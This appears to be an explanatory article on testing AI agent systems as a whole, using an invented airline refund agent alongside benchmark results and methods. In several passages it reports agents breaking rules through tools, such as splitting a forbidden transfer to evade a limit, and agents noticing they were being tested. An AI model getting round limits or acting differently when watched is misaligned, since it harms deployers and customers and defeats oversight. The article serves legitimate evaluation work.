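# Evaluating AI agents as whole systems: information access, policy adherence, escalation and accountability

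## What an agent system is and why testing the model is not enough

An AI agent is a language model that plans and takes actions over several steps by calling tools. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce a fitting continuation of the text it receives. A tool is a software function that the model can call, for example to look up a booking or issue a refund. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and carry out office routines. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), notes that the term has no settled definition. It instead describes agents by their common features: they plan, decide and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that a user sets.

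An agent system is an agent together with everything it needs to do its job: instructions, data sources, tools, permissions, automatic checks, a workflow and, usually, staff who take the cases it cannot finish. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, whether or not it built it. An evaluation of the system examines how all these parts work together. It checks whether the agent reads and reveals only what it should, follows the deployer's rules and hands over the right cases, and whether somebody answers for the result when it goes wrong.

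As a hypothetical example, an airline puts a refund agent in the chat window on its website. The agent reads bookings and the airline's policy articles. It must verify a customer's identity before it discloses anything. It can issue refunds of up to $300 on its own but needs a human employee's approval for larger ones. It handles 10,000 conversations a month.

### The parts of an agent system

IMDA lists eight components of a simple agent. The right-hand column fits them to the invented refund agent.

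| Component | What it does | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the text so far and produces the next message or tool call | A language model from an outside developer |
| Instructions | Set out the role and its limits in ordinary language | "Verify identity before you disclose anything" |
| Memory | Holds information from earlier exchanges or outside sources | The conversation so far, the policy articles |
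| Planning and reasoning | Breaks the task into steps | Verify, find the booking, read the fare rule, decide |
| Tools | Act on other systems | Booking lookup, article search, refund |
| Protocols | Give agents a standard way to reach tools and other agents | The connection to the booking database |
| Controls | Limit what the agent can see and do | The $300 limit, the approving employee |
| Logging and monitoring | Record what happened | The stored conversations and refunds |

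When the refund agent pays a customer, the model only produces text that names the refund tool, a booking and an amount. Ordinary software, called the harness or scaffold, reads that text, either runs the tool or doesn't, and returns the result to the model as more text. Whether a request becomes a payment therefore depends on code that the model's developer may never have seen. For this reason *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, treats a test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and the model working together. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark of agent safety over several turns of conversation, also includes the environment, treating safety as a property of a model in a particular harness and a particular environment.

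IMDA's "controls" cover three things. Access controls determine what the agent can reach. Human approvals require a person to sign off on certain actions. Guards are checks outside the model that can block or change an action before it takes effect. A refund tool that rejects any request above $300 is a guard, but a sentence in the instructions forbidding such refunds is not, because it works only if the model follows it. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant agent, IMDA recommends that deployers enforce human approval through the system where they can, since a model may "forget" a limit that exists only in its prompt.

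### What the agent may do and how far it decides

When people call an agent "powerful", they can mean that it has a large action-space or a high degree of autonomy, and IMDA separates the two. The action-space is the range of actions the agent can take, as determined by its tools and its permissions on them. Autonomy is the degree to which the agent decides for itself how to reach the goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much humans take part.

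Autonomy and action-space can vary independently. An agent that follows a fixed script but holds credentials to refund any amount has little autonomy and a wide action-space. An agent that decides freely how to research and answer a question about baggage rules, but can only reply, has high autonomy and a narrow action-space. A deployer who worries about the first agent should cut its permissions, because rewriting the script would not change what its credentials allow.

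IMDA describes four levels of agent autonomy, based on how people are involved. At the first, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the agent asks before significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, it asks only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a preset amount. At the fourth, people only observe, perhaps with an audit afterwards. The refund agent as a whole is at the third level, but that single label hides the fact that a $200 refund is in practice handled at the fourth. Most refunds may well be of that size.

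The two dimensions also affect different parts of a risk assessment. In IMDA's scheme, a failure is more severe when the agent has a wider scope of action, can access sensitive data, or takes actions that are hard to reverse. It is more likely when the agent is more autonomous or the task is more complex. Access to external systems increases both severity and likelihood, because it exposes the agent to hostile text and lets it do damage more widely.

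### The argument for testing the whole system

In July 2026, Singapore's AI Safety Institute published *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* for people who run these tests. It describes the model as the core engine and the system as the complete product around it. Its main example is hallucination, where a language model states falsehoods as fact. A general-purpose model might make up a historical event, while a customer-service chatbot might tell a customer about a refund policy that does not exist. A system that can act might also issue the wrong refund, claim to have done something it never did, or exceed its permitted limits. The institute concludes that a high rank on a public leaderboard does not guarantee that a model is fit for deployment, because it may still fail once it works with a company's own data, safeguards and multi-turn procedures.

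The refund-policy example is a good one because the fault in the model stays the same throughout. The example varies only who relies on the false statement and what they do next. The article offers guidance but no measurements, so the case for system-level testing has to rest on evidence from elsewhere and on an argument with two premises.

1. The harm that a deployed agent can do depends on the data it can reach, the permissions it holds, the rules it works under and the people who review it.
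2. Tests of the model alone leave these out, or hold them fixed at values that the tester chose.
3. Therefore tests of the model alone cannot bound the harm of a particular deployment.

The expected harm *H*(*M*, *C*) depends on both the model *M* and everything around it, *C*. A model test returns a score *T*(*M*), or at best *T*(*M*, *C*₀), where *C*₀ is the surroundings in the test. Two deployments with the same *M* but different *C* get the same score, yet their expected harm can differ by any amount, so no formula that uses only the score can give the correct expected harm for both.

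Testing the model alone cannot distinguish between two configurations of the refund agent that use the same model and identical instructions but different controls. In the first, the booking tool returns nothing until the customer has passed an identity check, and the refund tool rejects any request that would bring the total refunded on a booking above $300 unless an employee has approved it. In the second, the booking tool returns a booking for any valid reference number, the refund tool accepts any amount, and an employee reviews large refunds at the end of the month. Suppose that in both configurations the model grants an undeserved refund in one conversation in a thousand, or ten a month. The first loses at most $3,000 a month, provided that each conversation concerns one booking and the employee does not wrongly approve a larger refund. In the second, refunding ten long-haul tickets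 at $2,000 each would lose $20,000, and the system sets no limit on the loss. The configurations also differ in how well they protect privacy. A stranger who persuades the model to skip the identity check gets nothing from the first configuration but can get a customer's itinerary from the second.

That calculation favours model tests because it assumes the model's error rate is the same in both configurations. A model's surroundings change what it does as well as the consequences of its mistakes. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested this with a simulated bank ledger and a rule similar to the refund agent's, which banned single transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to get round the limit. Each model received the same prompts and rule in two setups, one where it could only reply in text and one where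 it had a working transfer tool. With text only, Llama 3.1 70B never advised breaking the rule. With the tool, it attempted or completed a forbidden transfer on 63% of plain requests, and on 85% of those that presented the transfer as something else, such as an internal adjustment. In one case the model declined to send $2,000 when it could only reply in text, but sent $1,000 twice when it had the tool. The equivalent for the refund agent would be issuing two $300 refunds, which the refund tool would allow if it applied the limit per request rather than per booking.

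This evidence covers one narrow task and two models that were already dated in 2026. The contrast is also less clear-cut than the abstract claims, because the second model, Mistral 7B, broke the rule in text as well, in up to 18% of cases under some kinds of prompt. But work on other models supports the same conclusion. In *Mind the GAP* (2026), six models sometimes refused a request in text while making the forbidden tool call. When the prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 did this in 211 of the 266 interactions where it refused in text. Prompts that stressed safety helped, but 219 such cases remained across the six models. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, also found that a model's refusal rate in chat is a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. A chat-only test can therefore be misleading even about what the model itself does, apart from the consequences.

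### A good enough model

One could accept all this and still argue that testing the model is enough. If a model never made a serious mistake in any surroundings, *H*(*M*, *C*) would be low for every *C*, and a test that established this would make it unnecessary to test the whole system. Airlines give trusted employees wide access for roughly this reason. As models improve, the details of the harness should matter less.

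Some measurements support this view. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) ran six leading models through four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three kinds of scaffold, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. Two of the scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than two percentage points. The third, which split each question among several model calls and dropped the multiple-choice options, lowered it by 7.3 points. The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in results, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. However, the effect of a scaffold varied widely between models. On the test of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. The benchmarks also consist of questions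 and answers, with no customer records to leak and no money to misdirect, so they leave out most of what *C* means for a refund agent.

When models take actions, the system around them still matters, even for better models. *V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 212 tasks, each with a hidden hazard, and checked by program whether the harm occurred. It tested 11 models in five harnesses, for a total of 51 combinations. Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code harness completed 92.0% of the harmless twin tasks but still caused verified harm on 20.9% of the hazardous ones. The choice of harness affected the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones, which did badly in every harness. This is the opposite of what the objection predicts. The 20.9% figure does not predict the rate of harm in ordinary use, because every hazardous task contained a deliberate trap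 and customer service is different work from programming.

Two further benchmarks differ on how much the harness changes the safety ranking of models. *HarnessRisk* (2026) compared 14 pairings of model and harness and found that safety rankings can change substantially from one harness to another. In *AgentS4D* (2026), the same model, Qwen3.7-Plus, was the safest in all four harnesses, and its rate of unsafe execution ranged only from 58.02% to 63.88%. A deployer could fairly take the second result as a reason to choose the model first, but the rest of the system still matters because even the safest model acted unsafely in more than half of these test runs.

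Some harms require no mistake by the model, so the objection would fail even if better models brought these rates close to zero. If the airline changes its fare rules and nobody updates the policy article, a flawless model will read the old article and pay out the wrong sum. If a thief has a passenger's booking reference and date of birth, and the identity check asks for nothing else, the thief's messages can match the passenger's word for word. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the general point in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology. In their example, a phishing email is an ordinary email with a link to a malicious web page, which the model writing the email never sees. Their essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they expect the argument to apply less strongly to accidents. The outdated policy article suggests that it also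 applies to accidents when the missing fact is outside the conversation.

### Cost, and results that do not travel

A more practical objection is that system tests are expensive and each covers only one deployment. A model developer tests once for thousands of customers. The airline would have to build a copy of its booking system, write test conversations and repeat the tests after every change, and a hotel chain couldn't use the results.

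The running costs are small. *Beyond Task Completion* (Akshathala, Adnan and colleagues, 2025) reports a cost of about six US cents per run for assessing an agent that manages cloud computing. At that price, fifty test conversations for the refund agent, run five times each, would cost around $15. The figure comes from another field and an older model, but the true cost would have to be a hundred times higher to matter to an airline. Even that small trial found a problem that checking only the end result would have missed. When asked to secure a storage folder that was open to the public, the agent completed the task in all three runs but followed the required order of steps in only one.

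Staff time is the main expense. Anthropic advises starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, and Singapore AISI also recommends a small, focused sample when resources are short. A small sample is good for finding common faults, but it can't rule out rare ones. If an agent completes 50 independent runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. For the refund agent, that would mean almost 600 bad conversations a month.

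System test results do not transfer from an airline's agent to a hotel's because the data, permissions and rules differ, and Singapore AISI lists the comparability of results across deployments among its open problems. This is not a reason to rely on model tests instead, because they are run without either company's data, permissions or rules and so have the same limitation for both. A second deployer can reuse test scripts, the simulated customers used in public benchmarks such as τ-bench, and the checks on individual tools, but it still has to run them on its own system.

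### What model tests still contribute

Model tests are still useful. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system, and that blanket statements either way do not help. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also allows exceptions. Some output, such as child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used, so a refusal built into the model is the right defence.

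Safety engineers have traditionally assessed a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on given roads at given speeds. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" work. Safety work on the most capable AI models is mostly "upstream", and tests whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. An airline cannot run such tests, but it has good reason to want the developer's results.

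Deployers can also use model tests as a filter. A model that cannot follow a ten-step instruction in a test will not follow the airline's refund rules, and a cheap public benchmark can rule it out before anyone builds a test environment. Model tests can also show how much the guards will have to block, if the test gives the model tools and counts attempts as well as completed harm. Yu and colleagues recorded blocked transfers for this reason. On requests that involved some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer 82% of the time when the environment blocked such calls. A refund tool with a firm limit would stop every such attempt, but an airline that looked only at its payment records would never learn how often the limit had been needed.

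## How a whole system is tested

Testers evaluate a whole agent system by letting the agent handle complete cases in a copy of the company's software and then examining what it did. Testing on an airline's live booking system, for example, would pay out real money and expose real passengers to the agent's mistakes. The usual format comes from *τ-bench*, a benchmark that Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) created at Sierra, a company that builds and deploys AI agents. It covers customer service for an online shop and an airline.

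### One test of the refund agent

Suppose the airline wants to know whether its refund agent handles partial refunds correctly. The tester starts with a database of invented records. In one, Maria Lind has paid $260 for a flexible ticket and $35 for a seat. A program restores the database to this state before every run, so a refund in one run cannot affect the next.

The tester then adds the policy (the airline's written rules for the task) and the tools. Under the policy, a customer who cancels a flexible ticket at least 24 hours before departure gets the fare back minus a $40 fee, and seat charges are not refundable. Lind should therefore get $220. The agent has the same instructions, articles and tools as in real use, except that the tools act on the copy. The copy also needs the same guards, such as the refund tool's $300 limit. Otherwise the tester would be testing a system that the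 airline does not run. In τ-bench, the tools reject a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out how many bags the customer must pay for.

A simulated user, a language model that plays the customer, receives a script that the agent cannot see. In this test, the script gives Lind's booking reference and date of birth. She wants the full $295, will accept $220 if the agent explains the deductions, and will refuse a voucher. Yao and colleagues wrote each script so that only one outcome would be correct. If this script didn't mention vouchers, the simulated user might accept one in some runs, and the tester would no longer have a single correct outcome to compare each run with.

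The conversation then runs until the simulated user ends it or the agent reaches a limit (30 actions in τ-bench). The simulated user sees the agent's messages but not its tool calls. A program saves every message, tool call and tool result in a record called the trajectory.

Next, a program compares the final database with the one a correct agent would have left. Lind's booking should be cancelled, her card should have one refund of $220, and nothing else should have changed. The program also searches the agent's messages for the figure 220. In τ-bench, the score for a run is *r* = *r*(action) × *r*(output), where each factor is 0 or 1. A correct refund therefore still scores zero if the customer never receives the information she asked for. These checks are fast and need no judgement, but they're crude, since the search for "220" would also succeed on "I cannot refund the $220".

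The last step is to grade the trajectory. Suppose the agent reads out Lind's itinerary, then asks for her date of birth, and then refunds $220. The final database is correct, so the run passes the database check, even though a stranger could have obtained the itinerary the same way. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this gap, giving the example of an agent that processes a return without the customer's confirmation. A program can catch the refund agent's mistake by checking that verification comes before any message with booking details. A person or an LLM judge, a language model that grades trajectories against written criteria, handles questions that are harder to reduce to a rule, such as whether the agent explained the fee misleadingly.

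### Outcomes, trajectories and parts

An outcome measure scores only the state in which a run ends, while a trajectory measure scores the steps the agent took to get there. A run can pass either one and fail the other. For example, the agent may take every required step and still leave Lind unpaid because the refund tool timed out. Tests of procedure depend on trajectory measures, but a tester can make them too strict. It usually doesn't matter whether the agent reads the fare rule before or after it opens the booking, so a test that required one exact sequence would fail good runs.

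Testers also distinguish end-to-end tests, like the Lind conversation, from component tests, which examine one part alone. A component test might send the refund tool a request for $301 and check that it refuses, or give the article search a hundred real questions and count how often it finds the right article. Such tests are easy to run and show where a fault lies. However, the system can fail even when every component passes. For example, the search might return the right article along with last year's version, and the agent might apply last year's fee. An end-to-end test would catch this, though the wrong refund alone would not reveal the cause.

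One way to find the cause of a failure is to replace one part of the system with a perfect version and rerun the same tasks. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this in *τ²-Bench*, the successor to τ-bench. In τ-bench, the simulated customer can only talk. In the new telecom tasks, the customer also has a phone that the agent cannot operate, so the agent has to talk the customer through the repair. The customer has 30 tools, for example to read the status bar or switch off airplane mode. The airline's equivalent would be a refund that the customer must confirm in an app.

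Barres and colleagues ran the telecom tasks in three ways. In the normal setup, the agent had to diagnose the fault and guide the user. In a "no-user" setup, it received a written summary of the problem and controlled every tool, including those on the phone. In an "oracle plan" setup, it received the correct sequence of tool calls and only had to carry it out with the user. GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower in the normal setup than in the no-user one, and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. A large part of the failures therefore came from working with the user, which a test of tool calls alone would have missed.

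The same method can separate search failures from reasoning failures. In March 2026, Sierra's *τ³-Bench* added a set of banking tasks in which the agent has to find its rules among 698 documents. The best model at the time, GPT-5.2, completed about 25% of the tasks. When the testers gave it exactly the documents it needed, it completed 40%. Better search could raise the score by about 15 percentage points, but the agent would still fail about 60% of the tasks.

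Removing one part of a system can also show what a benchmark measures. When Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4o without the policy, its success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the retail tasks. The agent could evidently complete most of the retail tasks by common sense. A high retail score was therefore weak evidence that an agent followed written rules, and an airline with unusual refund rules should not have relied on it.

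### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent can handle the same case correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") to measure this. It is the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* independent runs, averaged over tasks. If *c* out of *n* runs of a task succeed, the estimate for that task is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

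where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, and equals zero if *b* is larger than *a*. The formula considers every group of *k* runs that one could pick from the *n*, and gives the fraction of groups in which all the runs succeeded.

Suppose the refund agent gets Lind's case right in 6 of 8 runs. For *k* = 4, there are C(8, 4) = 70 possible groups of four runs, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain only successes. The estimated probability that four runs all succeed is therefore 15/70, or about 0.21. This method is correct on average because, if the true success probability is *p*, each group of *k* runs has probability *p*^*k* of containing only successes, so the expected fraction of such groups is also *p*^*k*. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power instead gives (6/8)⁴, or about 0.32. That method gives too high an answer on average because a lucky set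 of runs raises the fourth power by more than an unlucky set lowers it.

The older measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds. Its estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). The agent failed Lind's case in only two of eight runs, so every group of four runs includes a success and pass@4 is 1. This measure suits programming, where the user can generate four solutions and keep whichever passes the tests, but it doesn't suit refunds, because the airline cannot issue four and keep only the correct one.

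Two agents with the same average can differ greatly on pass^k:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.75 on every task | 1 on half the tasks, 0.5 on the rest |
| Average success rate | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| pass^8 | 0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10 | (1 + 0.5⁸)/2 ≈ 0.50 |

If real conversations resembled the test tasks, both agents would fail in about 2,500 of the airline's 10,000 conversations a month. With Agent B, the airline could find out which kinds of case go wrong and send those to employees, leaving the agent with cases it always gets right. This wouldn't work with Agent A, which can fail on any kind of case. Customers could also get a wrong decision from Agent A more easily by asking repeatedly. A customer who has no right to a refund can open a new chat and ask again, and if each attempt has a 25% chance of a wrong decision, eight attempts will produce at least one about 90% of the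 time, whatever the type of case. With Agent B, the customer would need a case from the half that the agent sometimes gets wrong.

These figures come from repeated runs of one script, in which only the wording of the conversation varies. Real customers with the same problem also differ in what they mention and how patient they are, so the test's pass^k may well be higher than the consistency the airline would see in use.

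### Current scores

When τ-bench appeared in 2024, the best agent tested, GPT-4o, succeeded on 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. The telecom tasks were harder still for 2025 models. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of them, and almost none of those that needed more than seven actions.

The telecom tasks no longer separate the best models. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* page, which collects results for 30 models, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. Even if these figures are slightly off, they leave almost no room for improvement. The standard set has 114 tasks, so a score of 99.3% means an average of less than one failure per pass.

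Scores on the older domains are lower, but part of the remaining gap may come from errors in the tests. Sierra reports that text agents that reason before answering score about 85% on the tasks it reuses for voice tests. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page lists GPT-5.1 first on the airline tasks alone, at 80.0%. OpenRouter routes customers' requests to companies that host models, and it chose this test to compare those hosts rather than the models, so the top score on its list is not necessarily the best possible.

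Scores on the banking tasks were still low in the first half of 2026. After the 25% result at launch, Sierra reported about 63 points of headroom in a post that discussed Claude Opus 4.7, which implies a best score of about 37%. Newer models have probably done better. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, still used the banking tasks in its composite index in August but replaced them with another test in September.

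Success also depends on the channel the customer uses. Sierra's voice tests use the τ-bench tasks but make the agent listen and speak. In the March 2026 results, voice agents completed 31–51% of tasks with clean audio and 26–38% with accents, noise and interruptions. Many failures began when the agent misheard one letter of a name or email address and could not verify the customer. By April the best voice agent had reached 67%. An airline that added a telephone line to its refund agent would therefore need to test it again, even if the policy, tools and limits stayed the same.

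### Reliability apart from average success

Even a score near 100% comes from one set of conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the task is repeated or those conditions change. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided them into twelve measures.

| Dimension | What it measures | Example for the refund agent |
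|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions in a similar order, and similar costs | Lind gets $220 every time |
| Robustness | How much of the normal success rate survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions | The agent copes when the booking tool times out |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates good runs from bad | Refunds that it rates 90% certain are right nine times in ten |
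| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | It never refunds the wrong amount |

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as web research. Each agent ran every task five times. The team also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed the format of data and tool interfaces. They asked agents to rate their own confidence at the end and used an LLM judge to look for rule violations.

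Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months of model releases, much less than accuracy did. The gains were moderate on τ-bench, which tests customer service tasks, and barely visible on GAIA, so the overall result somewhat understates progress in customer service. Across runs, agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. The refund agent could therefore verify a customer before disclosing an itinerary in one run and after disclosing it in another.

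Most models performed well when tools failed or formats changed, but many remained sensitive to rewording. This is a weakness in customer service, where people phrase the same request in different ways. Recent models estimated their own chance of success more accurately and broke fewer rules. The most common violation across the models was a wrong charge or refund.

The weak trend may be partly due to how the study measures consistency of outcomes. For a task with observed success rate *p*, the score is (2*p* − 1)². It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. With enough runs, this correctly ranks Agent B (0.5) above Agent A (0.25). But if a model improves from never solving a task to solving it in four runs out of five, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0.36, while its pass^k rises. Rabanser and colleagues designed the measure to be independent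 of success, which is reasonable, but a deployer should read it alongside pass^k.

The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It covers only two benchmarks, with one harness each, and includes only 26 airline tasks. The overall score gives equal weight to consistency, robustness and predictability, but another team could weight them differently. The score deliberately excludes safety because an average could hide a rare but disastrous violation.

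Rabanser and colleagues also argue that agents should be required to be more reliable the more autonomy they have. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to an employee who checks its work, yet unacceptable when it acts alone. The refund agent pays out $200 with nobody checking, so it should meet the stricter requirement.

### Faults in the simulated user and the answer key

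All these results depend on the test being sound, and the simulated user often introduces errors. Barres and colleagues had two people check each conversation in a sample for mistakes by the simulated user. They found mistakes in 47% of 100 airline conversations, 40% of 50 retail conversations and 16% of 50 telecom conversations. Most were harmless, but some made it impossible for the agent to complete the task. This happened in 13% of the airline conversations, 12% of the retail ones and 6% of the telecom ones. For instance, the simulated user might ask for something that contradicted its script.

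Based on the airline figures, even a perfect agent would score only about 87%. If the simulated customer's fatal mistakes occurred at random, the agent's pass^8 would be 0.87⁸, or about 0.33, and a tester might blame the agent for inconsistency that the customer caused. The simulated customer made fewer mistakes in the telecom domain, which Barres and colleagues attribute to the simulated phone. When the agent asks what the status bar shows, the customer can look it up with a tool and has less to invent.

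Yao and colleagues partly defend imperfect simulated users, arguing that real customers also misunderstand things and an agent should cope. This is fair if a good agent could still recover from the misunderstanding, but not if the simulated customer asks for the wrong thing and the test marks the agent down for doing it. A better way to include difficult customers is to write them into the script. Barres and colleagues did this with an office administrator who is comfortable with phones and an anxious retired librarian who is not, and agents tended to do better with the administrator.

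The answer key can be wrong as well. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an audit by Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the other 24, including wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy rose markedly on the clean tasks. The measured quality of the agents' confidence also improved, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer is scored as overconfident when the key is wrong. Sierra has since corrected many tasks in all three older domains, so scores from before and after March 2026 are not strictly comparable.

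To catch faulty tasks, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined those it rarely or never solved. This catches impossible tasks, but not a wrong answer key that the agent happens to match. For the telecom tasks, Barres and colleagues used a program to combine small faults, each with a known repair, and confirmed that a task counted as solved only after all its repairs were made. The airline could similarly use its fare rules to compute the correct refund from the fare, the fee and the date instead of entering it by hand.

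An agent that does nothing can score well even when the key is correct. In some τ-bench tasks the agent should reject the request, so the correct final database may be identical to the starting one. If the key also requires no particular information in the reply, an agent that never calls a tool gets full marks on those tasks. Suppose 20 of the airline's 50 test cases concern nonrefundable tickets, and the program checks only the database. An agent that does nothing would score 40%, and its pass^8 would also be 40%, because it does nothing every time. The tester can detect this problem by running such an agent before any real one. The tester can also require agents to give the customer the correct reason for a refusal, and report the refusal cases separately.

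### Judges that misgrade and agents that notice the test

Trajectory grading raises its own problems, which government institutes studied in their third joint testing exercise. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise, which included participants from the European Commission and eight countries, among them Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom. The exercise was first published in July 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), so the unnamed models it tested are now old. The institutes were mainly interested in method, and their lessons about it are less dated than the scores.

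*International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, describes an exercise that in part tested two models as agents on fraud and on leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two other models judged the trajectories, and people fluent in each language graded them too. On average, one judge model disagreed with the human graders about 23% of the time and the other about 28%. In most languages the judge models were more lenient than people. In one case, a judge model recognised that the agent had begun a harmful task but still classified the result as an outright refusal.

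Some of this disagreement comes from hard questions rather than bad judges. The human graders also differed among themselves, for example on whether an agent may send a doctor personal data without removing the patient's name. Other errors came from the judges' instructions, which asked them to decide whether each task was malicious even though the testers already knew. France's team left this question out of its version, which seems sensible because the judges repeatedly mistook malicious requests for harmless ones. Seah and colleagues advise testers to agree on how to handle ambiguous cases before grading starts and to test the judge's instructions on difficult examples.

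Much smaller error rates can still mislead when violations are rare. Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 2% of test runs. The judge catches 70% of these runs and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It agrees with the truth in 94.5% of all runs, which sounds good. But it flags 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.3% of runs, three times the true rate, and fewer than a quarter of the flagged runs contain a real violation. If people grade a large enough sample to measure both error rates, the tester can correct the total:

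(0.063 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.02.

The correction recovers how often violations occur but not which runs contain them, so somebody still has to read the flagged trajectories.

The exercise also shows why testers should measure safety separately from competence. The two agents passed about 46% and 23% of tasks on average, but a failure did not always mean harm. On harmless tasks, an agent also failed if it refused or could not operate the tools, and in English about 30% of harmless tasks ended in such execution failures. Counting refusals as failures stops an agent from scoring well by declining everything. But if clumsy tool use counts as a safety failure, a weak agent looks dangerous, and a more capable one might pass more tasks without being any more careful. The refund agent's testers would do better to record one of three results for each run: completed correctly, failed harmlessly,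 or broke a rule. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) followed up with a joint evaluation of data leakage in routine use, where nobody is attacking the agent.

The test environment can also cause failures. In the cybersecurity part of the exercise, the agents ran into bugs in the test machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. More capable agents might have worked around these bugs, but the measured success rates may still be too low. Testers therefore need to read the trajectories of failed runs before attributing the failures to the agent.

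Finally, an agent may notice that it is in a test. Seah and colleagues found at least seven English trajectories, two from one model and five from the other, in which the agent appeared aware of the simulation. In one, the agent created a fake identity and applied for a social security number, then warned that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It is unclear whether the agent would have refused if it had believed the application was real, so the run is poor evidence of how it would behave in use. An agent could also behave better in a test than in use.

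Seven cases out of 312 English runs is a small share, but it counts only agents that put their suspicion in writing. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tasks and tools. Some of theirs revealed the test, or at least hindered the agent, such as a simulated search of the code-sharing site GitHub that did not accept the site's usual search terms. For the refund agent, the copy should have plausible passenger names, future flight dates, and the same error messages as the real booking system.

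## What the agent may read, use and disclose

To refund Maria Lind, the agent has to read her booking, apply the fare rule and tell her the result. Each step can go wrong even if she receives the correct $220 refund. The agent might open records unrelated to her ticket, or repeat an internal note to her. An evaluator can sort such mistakes by asking four questions about each piece of information: whether the agent can reach it, whether the task needs it, whether the recipient may have it, and whether it is correct and current.

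Any one of these can fail while the other three hold:

| Question | A failure of this kind alone |
|---|---|
| Can the agent reach it? | Lind's fare is in a partner airline's system, which times out. The agent needs the fare, Lind may know it and the record is accurate, but the agent cannot see it. |
| Does the task need it? | The agent loads ten years of Lind's trips to work out a fee that depends only on this ticket. It has permission, the records are accurate and they are her own. |
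| May the recipient have it? | Lind's brother asks about her refund. The agent needs her itinerary to calculate it and finds the right one, but then reads the itinerary out to him. |
| Is it correct and current? | The agent finds the fee article, which it needs and may quote to anyone, but the article gives last year's fee of $25 instead of $40. |

An agent can also have access to more information than it needs. If its login opens the crew's medical records, only the model's behavior prevents a leak. Software outside the model should enforce access limits.

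Asking whether the task needs the data tests for data minimisation, the rule that an agent should retrieve, keep and disclose no more than the task requires. Asking whether the recipient may have the data is harder, because the same fact can be appropriate to share with one person but not with another. This question is usually approached through Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity". *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of privacy leaks in agents' conversations, summarises the theory as saying that sharing information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. A patient expects a doctor, but not a bank's loan officer, to see her medical data. Similarly, an airline's agent should pass a passenger's wheelchair request to the gate staff but not to the employer who paid for her ticket. The airline therefore can't decide what the agent may disclose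 just by labelling some database fields "sensitive" and the rest "safe".

The four questions also need different tests. A component test with the agent's own login shows what the agent can reach. Testers have to examine trajectories to find out whether it reads too much, and check every outgoing message, email and calendar entry to find out who received what. To test correctness, they have to compare the article the agent relied on with the airline's official fare table.

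### Twelve routine tasks in two test environments

The Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes jointly evaluated agents on most of these questions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve tasks in which nobody tries to hack or trick the agent.

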